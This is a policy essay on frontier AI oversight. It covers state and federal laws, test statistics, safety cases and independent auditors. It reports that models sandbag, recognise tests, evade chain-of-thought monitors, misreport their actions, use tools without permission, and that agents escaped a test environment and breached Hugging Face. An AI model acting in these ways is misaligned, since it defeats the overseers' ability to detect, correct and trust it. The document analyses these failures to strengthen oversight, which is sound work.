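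On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. No one could sue a company for breaking the accord if it dismissed its auditor or released a model over its board committee's objections. Other laws would still apply, so the company could be liable, for example, if it misled investors about having an auditor.

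The accord may still have some effect. Six rivals have made the same public promise, so each can point to the others' failures. An employee who objects to a release can also cite the company's signature. From 2028, Illinois law will also require an outside auditor for signatories that count as large frontier developers.

Anthropic's experience shows how easily a company can withdraw such a promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company can argue that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. That may be true, but Anthropic “dropped”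 the commitment for the circumstances in which keeping it would have put the company at a disadvantage.

California's SB 53 had been in force for almost two months by then, but it did not prevent this. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary document. Even if the pledge had been part of the legal framework, the attorney general could have enforced it only until Anthropic removed it. A large developer can materially change its framework without anyone's permission, though it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

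### A federal bill without a final text

Congress may replace some of these state rules. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a broader draft that also covered subjects such as workforce development and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The bill would extend Illinois's idea of a mandatory independent audit to the whole country. It would also require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

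The dispute is mainly about what happens to state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors want companies to have one national standard. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a different version, in which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

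A state could set a limit on failed stop commands under Trahan's outline, but the July version might take away its power to do so. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes both plans.

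The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's bill record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been since its introduction. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, after winning majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That makes a federal minimum more likely than a ceiling. But the president can veto a bill, and his administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for frontier rules in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For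 AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 provides that it will not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Is it too early to set a standard?

The experts whom Newsom convened after his veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They argued that developers know far more about their models than governments do, and that greater transparency would give lawmakers the evidence they need to write good rules. One of their examples was the tobacco industry, which knew smoking was dangerous and hid its research for decades. If companies had been required to disclose what they knew, governments could have acted sooner. The experts also warned that early choices in regulation are hard to reverse.

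In SB 53's opening findings, the California Legislature similarly noted that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty would cover the developers that fell short and give the state information it could use later.

There is still no agreed way to measure whether people control a frontier model, and a test written into law could soon be useless. For example, a law that used METR's time-horizon tasks as its standard would already need rewriting, because they are now too easy for the best models. A poor standard could also do harm if developers designed their models to pass it and regulators stopped looking for other problems.

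But the state laws collect less evidence than this argument needs. Each developer picks its own tests, so a regulator may be unable to tell from their frameworks which company has the best-controlled model. Illinois requires summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to compare only if the companies have measured the same thing. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, and California's annual report on incidents will contain only anonymised totals. The expert report had also recommended outside evaluation so that governments would not have to take companies at their word, but SB 53 lets developers decide how much outside evaluation to use.

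California's law provides only a narrow way to improve its rules as evidence accumulates. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine who the law covers. It doesn't have to review what the law requires of those developers. New York and Illinois do better, because their agencies must include any recommended changes to the law in their annual reports. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If METR's estimate of a doubling every 131 days held, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double between five and six times from January 2027 to January 2029.

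Critics can also cite this lack of mature knowledge against the state laws. If nobody knows how to show that a model is under control, the developer doesn't know either, yet these laws let it release the model. Medicine regulators, by contrast, normally make a company keep testing a drug until it can show that the drug is safe and effective. The company can't sell the drug in the meantime just because it has described its methods well. AI has no equivalent of the clinical trial, which took decades to develop, so lawmakers could not simply copy that system.

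However, they could require every large developer to run a small set of common tests and report the results in the same form, without setting a pass mark. One test might count how often a model delays or avoids a stop command, and a regulator could replace it when advances in models made it obsolete. The results would give lawmakers comparable figures to use when they set a safety standard, without committing anyone to one prematurely.

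## What could tests and safety arguments prove to a regulator?

If every large developer counted how often its model delays or avoids a stop command, regulators could compare the figures. They would still have to work out what they can conclude from those figures about a model that millions of people will use in situations no tester tried.

It is much easier for a test to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network even once, it clearly has the ability. If it fails 50 times, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. It may also have held back on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly deployed when it came out in September, could sandbag without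 detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors.

The same is true of bad behaviour. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what its own tests had found. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and that it sometimes pushed ahead with a task or reached for outside tools without permission. Those failures were reason enough to hold the model back, but a clean result would have been much weaker evidence that it was safe.

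Test results also apply only to the conditions the testers tried. In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that tests are most useful when they match the range and length of the tasks a model will do in real use. The company turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use. But tests built from past failures are best at catching the same failures again.

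### How many clean trials are enough?

The developer that released its agent after three failed stops in 100 trials did so because 3% was below its 5% limit. The true failure rate could still be well above 5%. If it were 7.6%, about one in 20 sets of 100 trials would have three failures or fewer. So the trials had not shown that the agent met the developer's own limit.

A test with no failures also leaves some doubt. Suppose an agent fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean result to be the rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance, so they solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The answer, called the 95% upper bound, is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small.

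The table applies the rule to an agent whose users send 10,000 stop commands a day.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 every 100 days |

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this kind of reasoning to argue that testing alone would take too long to establish the extreme reliability that people expected of critical software, such as the programs that help fly an airliner.

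AI developers have an advantage here because they can run many copies of a model at once. If each trial takes an hour, three million trials would take one copy about 342 years, but 1,000 copies could finish in about four months. Making the trials independent and representative is harder. A developer might reach three million by writing 100 situations and rewording each one 30,000 times. If the agent resists a stop command only in a situation outside those 100, the rewordings will never reveal it. The developer would have learned a lot about the 100 situations, but its evidence about all the others would be closer to the first row of the table than the last.

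### What if the model recognises the test?

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The cars emitted far more on the road. More laboratory tests would not have exposed this, because the cars would have passed those too. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

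Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, for example because test scenarios tend to be tidier than real work. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to show this "evaluation awareness" and to exploit loopholes in tests. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

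An illustrative calculation shows how much evidence a regulator could lose to evaluation awareness. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden harmful tendency, and that a test catches 90% of these models and never flags a harmless one. All 900 harmless models pass, and so do ten of the harmful ones. A regulator who knows only that a model passed should put the chance of a hidden tendency at 10 in 910, or 1.1%, down from 10% before the test.

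Now suppose that harmful models usually detect the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them. Then 80 harmful models pass along with the 900 harmless ones, and the chance that a model that passed is harmful is 80 in 980, or 8.2%. The certificate looks the same, but the regulator has learned almost nothing, because the chance was already only 10% before the test.

A second test helps only if it can catch harmful models that the first one missed. If a model has a 10% chance of being harmful, passing two independent tests that each catch 90% of harmful models would cut that chance to about 0.1%. But a model that recognised the first test will probably recognise a similar one.

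The result also depends on the starting figure of 10%, and nobody knows what that figure should be for a real model. A regulator who started at 50% would end at 9% after a pass on the good test and 44% after a pass on the bad one. Two regulators could therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether to allow the model.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. Developers can also measure how often a model recognises a test. OpenAI's training guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, advise them to track this and to set levels at which they would block a model. Such a limit would be a useful safeguard if the measurement is sound. But if testers count how often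 a model writes that it may be in a test, a model that stops writing this will score better even if it still recognises tests just as often.

### Is a model's written reasoning good evidence?

Many frontier models work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can monitor this text and raise an alarm if the model writes that it plans to cheat. The text can also help a regulator interpret a test. If an agent stops on command but first writes that it had better cooperate because this is probably a test, the regulator will know that the result is only weak evidence that the agent would stop in real use.

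This evidence became less dependable with Astra. OpenAI's system card, its technical report on the model, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI measured this in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it tried to get the model to evade monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer do what developers now expect of it.

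OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked Astra to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. In one test, telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

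However, most of these results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. It also reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did, and received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in the simulation of Codex tasks.

But the good news about behaviour may depend partly on the same monitoring. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehave in 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. With these invented numbers, Astra would get half as many flags for identical behaviour. The problem may be small for obvious actions such as deleting a file, because a model's actions are visible even when its reasoning isn't. It would be larger for sandbagging, where the only visible sign is mediocre work. A regulator should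 therefore ask how many planted violations the monitor catches with each model before comparing the flags.

Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring a model's chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to the technology news site The Stack. Developers can avoid some of the damage to this monitoring by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that score models in training, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend. If a grader sees the reasoning and penalizes suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

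A change in how developers build models could do more harm than a careless grader. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers. A looped model passes data through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its work without producing text. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and extending it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry standard for readable reasoning. Without one, each developer would have a commercial reason to give up some readability for a more efficient model.

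For now, a model's written reasoning can justify suspicion better than trust. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, but a model may also plan to cheat without writing it down.

### Can researchers look inside the model instead?

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. It could in principle provide evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI already uses a simple form of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that small programs, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers or probes, check every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces for patterns in its internal activity that may signal a problem. When a probe finds something, other AI systems examine the model's reasoning and actions, and may alert a person. The whole system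 adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.

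This is a useful result, but OpenAI's engineers had the incident in mind when they improved the system, so it was bound to do well. A later case is more persuasive because nobody had planned it. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured server. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Even so, we can't infer the system's miss rate from one success, because an escape that nobody noticed would not appear in the record.

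Both cases tested the monitoring system as a whole, so they don't show how much the probes contributed. Researchers train a probe on examples of the behaviour they want to find, such as deception, and it may miss forms of that behaviour that look different inside the model. A negative probe result is therefore the same kind of evidence as a clean test, and a regulator would need to know how often the probe misses a real problem.

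### How does a safety case work?

None of this evidence is strong enough to justify trust in a very capable model by itself. A safety case is a way of combining different kinds of evidence. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. It has four main parts:

1. **The claim** states what the system will or won't do, in which setting and for how long. The writers usually divide it into smaller claims.
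2. **The argument** explains why the evidence supports each claim, and deals with the ways in which the claim could be false.
3. **The evidence** consists of test results, design documents, inspections and records from use.
4. **The conditions** are the assumptions behind the argument. If one of them no longer holds, the case is void until someone revises it.

People who write safety cases often neglect the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a template for AI safety cases in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test does not establish that claim on its own. The safety case's writers would also have to give reasons to think that the test is no harder than a real attack and that the testers got the model's best performance.

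According to Feakins and colleagues, the United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other safety-critical industries followed. The approach suits technologies for which a regulator can't write a detailed rulebook. The regulator sets a goal, the operator argues that its plant meets the goal, and the regulator checks the argument for flaws. This would partly solve a problem lawmakers faced in California and New York, where nobody could say in advance which tests a frontier model should pass. But it would require regulators who understand the models well enough to reject a bad argument.

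Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and firing birds into it is one check among many. AI researchers have mostly started their safety cases after training, and argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it.

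AI developers can't fully copy the engine makers, because nobody designs a model's behaviour part by part. But they choose the training data, the rewards and the architecture, and they could defend those choices in a safety case begun before training. A developer that wanted to use looped Transformers would then have to explain in advance how it would make up for people losing the ability to read the model's reasoning.

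### What has OpenAI proposed?

OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models act as people intend. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards success. It said documentation for such training should ideally amount to a safety case.

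The company did not promise to meet that standard before every large run. The Indian Express quotes it calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also do not cover a model's use after training. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

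Thezvi doubts that even full compliance with the September guidelines would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he thinks they are far better than current practice. Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a training run. All three work for the company that wants to train the model, so their approval can't replace a regulator's.

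From November, an outside group, Apollo Research, is to assess four claims that complement OpenAI's safety cases. As thezvi lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the claims are that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke models to do so, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. These claims are more useful than a general assurance of safety because each could separately turn out to be false. OpenAI's findings in Astra will make the claim about monitors hard to support.

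### A safety case for staying within scope

Suppose the benefits agency wants to show a regulator that its agent will stay within its authorised scope. The agent may read a claimant's file and tax record, ask the claimant for documents that the award depends on, and pay awards up to a fixed amount. It may not change records or ask for anything else.

The agency argues that, over the next six months, the agent will overstep undetected in fewer than one in 10,000 claims. In outline, its case might look like this.

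| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The written scope covers every tool and record the agent can reach | An engineer compares the scope with the agent's actual permissions | The agency adds a tool or a permission |
| The agent is unable to change records or exceed the payment limit | Security testers, helped by other AI agents, try to get around both limits and fail | Someone finds a flaw, or a more capable model replaces this one |
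| **Weakest step:** where software can't block an overstep, the agent commits one in fewer than one claim in 1,000 | The agent handles 3,000 realistic test claims without overstepping | The agent recognises the tests, or real claims differ from the test claims |
| Monitors catch at least nine in ten oversteps in time to undo them | They catch all 30 oversteps that inspectors plant | The agent's reasoning becomes harder to read, or it hides what it has done |

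If the last two steps hold, the agent will overstep undetected in fewer than one claim in 10,000. At 4,000 claims a day, that could still mean two such oversteps every five days, and the regulator would have to decide whether claimants should bear that risk.

The third step has the weakest support because it depends on the agent's own behaviour. Software can easily block a payment above the limit, but it can't so easily tell a proper request for a payslip from an improper one for medical records. Running enough trials would be easy, because the agent could process 3,000 test claims in less than a day, but it is hard to show that the agent would behave the same way with real claimants. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own tests of authorised scope less than a month after the company had praised the model's predecessor for improving on them, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about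 the next.

The fourth step may also fail together with the third. An agent that oversteps by mistake will probably leave a clear record for the monitors, but it may hide what it did if it oversteps on purpose. The 30 planted cases would then be little help in estimating how often monitors would catch it.

The agency could strengthen the case by relying less on the agent's choices. For example, it could restrict the agent to standard letters that ask only for permitted documents. OpenAI takes a similar approach in training. Because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, it relies heavily on containment, such as training frontier models without access to the live internet. However, an agent that can send only standard letters will be less help to a claimant with unusual circumstances.

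The agency could also start the agent on real claims and have caseworkers approve every letter and payment for the first few weeks. This would show how the agent handles those claims, but it would be slow, and the agent might behave differently once the caseworkers stopped checking.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so they may look for evidence that supports this conclusion and neglect evidence against it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

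Safety engineers call this kind of exercise "paper safety". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar objection to safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case does collect evidence. Its writers start by identifying hazards, gather evidence about each one during development, and keep revising the case until the system is retired. Paper safety results from writing the case at the end to justify a decision managers have already made.

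That is a fair defence of the method, but the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience of it, and AI developers have much less. They also face strong commercial pressure to release, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on their good habits. OpenAI's guidelines include a section for dissent, in which staff imagine that the training run has gone wrong and explain why. An influential paper by Clymer and colleagues went further and suggested that someone also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Even so, a regulator could keep the safety case and pay a separate team to write the strongest case against a model.

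However, better arguments can't make up for missing evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes basic safety cases as already feasible but predicts that future systems will require significant research breakthroughs. It is hard to predict how a model will cause harm when nobody fully understands its inner workings and people can use it for almost anything. In the benefits example, the regulator could accept the first two steps today and refuse the third until the agency had better evidence.

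Frequent releases also make review harder. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so its operator and regulator can spend years on its safety case. If a regulator took six months to review a frontier model, the developer would often have replaced it before the ruling. Limits outside the model can stay in place from one version to the next, which would save some of the review work.

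## Who can check a developer's claims independently?

A regulator can reject a weak safety case only if somebody finds the weakness. With frontier models, the developer runs most of the tests, chooses which results to publish and usually decides who else gets access. Independent checkers need enough access to show when a developer's claim is wrong, and the freedom to report what they find.

### What could a checker see?

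The easiest way to check a model is to use it as a customer would, sending requests through its public interface and studying the answers. This is called black-box access. With white-box access, the checker can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, training data, documents and internal test results. A checker could go further and work inside the company all year, talking to staff and watching decisions as they happen.

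| Access | What she could learn about an agent that is supposed to obey stop commands | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often it stops in the situations she tries | Whether it recognised the test, or what it does in other situations |
| Full model internals | Whether stronger attacks or a little extra training make it resist | Why it learned to resist, or which failures the developer has already seen |
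| Company records and staff | What the training rewarded, and what the company's own tests found | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned, and what changes after she leaves |
| Continuous presence | Whether the company keeps to its safeguards when a release is late | What the company hides from her |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone isn't enough for a rigorous audit, because a checker can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose an agent resists a stop command only when the conversation contains a particular sequence of three words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 32 years. A checker with white-box access can guide her search by using the model's internals to work out which changes to a request push it towards resisting, though she may still miss the sequence.

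Black-box access also hides the reason for a good result. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the refusal may come from a filter the developer put around the model. A checker who can't switch the filter off doesn't know what the model would do for an employee who uses it without one. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

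Further training helps evaluators detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. If a model fails a hacking test but passes after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the skill already.

Anthropic published a small experiment in 2025 that supports the case for deeper access. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters, and these teams knew there was something to find.

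*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how a system behaves in practice. That argument is weaker now that models may recognise a test and behave differently. But it is still a good reason to reject audits based on documents alone, since documents may describe what the developer intended rather than what the model does.

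Developers reasonably worry that wider access could let someone steal the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it. Auditors could also work in secure rooms under confidentiality agreements, as auditors in other industries already do. Whatever the arrangement, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether "independently tested" meant an afternoon with the public interface or three months with the weights.

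### How much can an audit establish?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading third-party audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on such audits, led the proposal.

At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and mostly examines one system. She could establish that a particular version passed particular tests, but not that the company had shown her its worst results or that a more capable model used internally was safe.

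A level 2 auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. She could check whether managers follow a safety policy by comparing it with meeting records and staff interviews. A company that had carefully prepared its records and staff might still mislead her.

Auditors would make fewer assumptions at level 3, and at level 4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Level 4 would be very demanding because auditors would have to know, for example, that the model they examined was the one the company runs, and that the company was not hiding another model in a data centre they never visited. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is feasible yet. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

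A regulator who suspects a developer of lying can't yet order an audit that would determine whether it is. Lower-level audits are still useful because most failures probably involve carelessness or wishful thinking more than elaborate fraud, and a level 2 auditor could find carelessness and wishful thinking.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want findings, like safety cases, to lapse when an assumption behind them no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as management, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly.

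Several of the paper's many authors work for groups that already assess AI companies, and so may benefit if audits become common. But they acknowledge the weaknesses of current audits and propose a body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

### Who checks frontier models now?

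The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before their release. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it has no power to test a model without the developer's consent. A September 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model.

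The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a law to put the institute on a statutory footing, and OpenAI has suggested giving the institute a central role in any new UK rules. A statutory footing would protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it. To prevent another case like Mythos 5.1, the law would also have to let the institute demand a model from its developer.

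The EU can make such demands through its AI Office, and since June 2026 it has also had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel warns that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, the European Commission can use its investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

In the United States, nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research do much of the outside checking, by agreement with the developers. In August METR reported on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the work used about $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI provided free. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages they had exchanged, although a version of the same model had taken part in the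 attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

People could not easily have read the messages instead. At 30 seconds a message, one person would need about 73 eight-hour days for the messages alone, and the whole investigation took six days. METR could have reduced the conflict by using another company's model, or by having people reread a random sample. If they reread 300 messages and found none misdescribed, the model's overall error rate would probably be below 1%. But the sample could easily miss a dishonest model's errors, because the model would need to misdescribe only the few messages that mattered.

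### Have the embedded evaluators arrived?

In September 2026, after the hacking incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies to verify that developers keep their safety commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this in an essay on slowing AI development.

OpenAI has arranged for Apollo Research to assess four specific claims about its safeguards. Thezvi called this "somewhat" embedding evaluators, which seems fair, because checking those claims is a narrower job than watching how the company makes decisions.

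METR's study of AI research at Anthropic came closer to providing an inside view. METR had begun the study by about 20 August, before Amodei made his promise. The study shows that a developer can give outsiders this kind of access, but not that Anthropic has set up a permanent arrangement.

The heavy redactions in that study raise the question of who controls what an embedded evaluator publishes. In June, Anthropic itself proposed rules for independent evaluators, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and could try the developer's most capable models. They would then publish a review saying whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. Readers could then find out that a redaction was unjustified without seeing the information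 it hid.

In a September letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked for similar terms, including full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff. They also asked developers to admit several evaluation groups, so that no group's view would be the only one.

### Why might a checker hold back?

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the labs", CalMatters reports. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says other evaluators have told her they feel they have to be careful so that companies will let them back in, and she asks what they avoid saying.

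This testimony doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding, but softening would be hard to detect, because an evaluator can drop an awkward test or choose a milder word without writing anything false. Even a charity that takes no money from developers would have a reason to please them, because it can't study unreleased models if developers stop sharing them.

Embedding evaluators could make this worse. An evaluator who works in the developer's building every day will see more, but she will also get to know the people whose work she criticises and may hope to work with them. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. Rotation, one of Laux's principles of institutionalised distrust, would help too.

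### What California's two laws require

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems, but neither law requires developers to have their models checked.

The first, SB 813, creates an official status for auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), calls them independent verification organizations. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons that include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

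An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, if neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but the developer can still hire a more lenient organisation next time.

The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to do business in California. Their main incentive to do so is that, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit as evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A 2025 version would have gone much further by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Lawmakers did well to drop the idea, because it would have let developers buy legal protection from a certifier of their own choosing.

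In July 2026 the bill still included a state commission that would have written safety standards, including criteria for judging whether a system's risks were appropriate for its purpose. Lawmakers dropped the commission, and under the enacted law the state judges whether an auditor is competent but does not set a safety standard for the auditor to apply.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered" audit, which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under the independence rules described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or have a financial interest in the company beyond a reasonable fee. They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months, and nobody may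 seek a job there while working on the audit.

An earlier version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), would also have barred auditors from joining the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law has no such ban, so an auditor who can't discuss a job with the company until she has signed her report may still be influenced by the hope of working there later.

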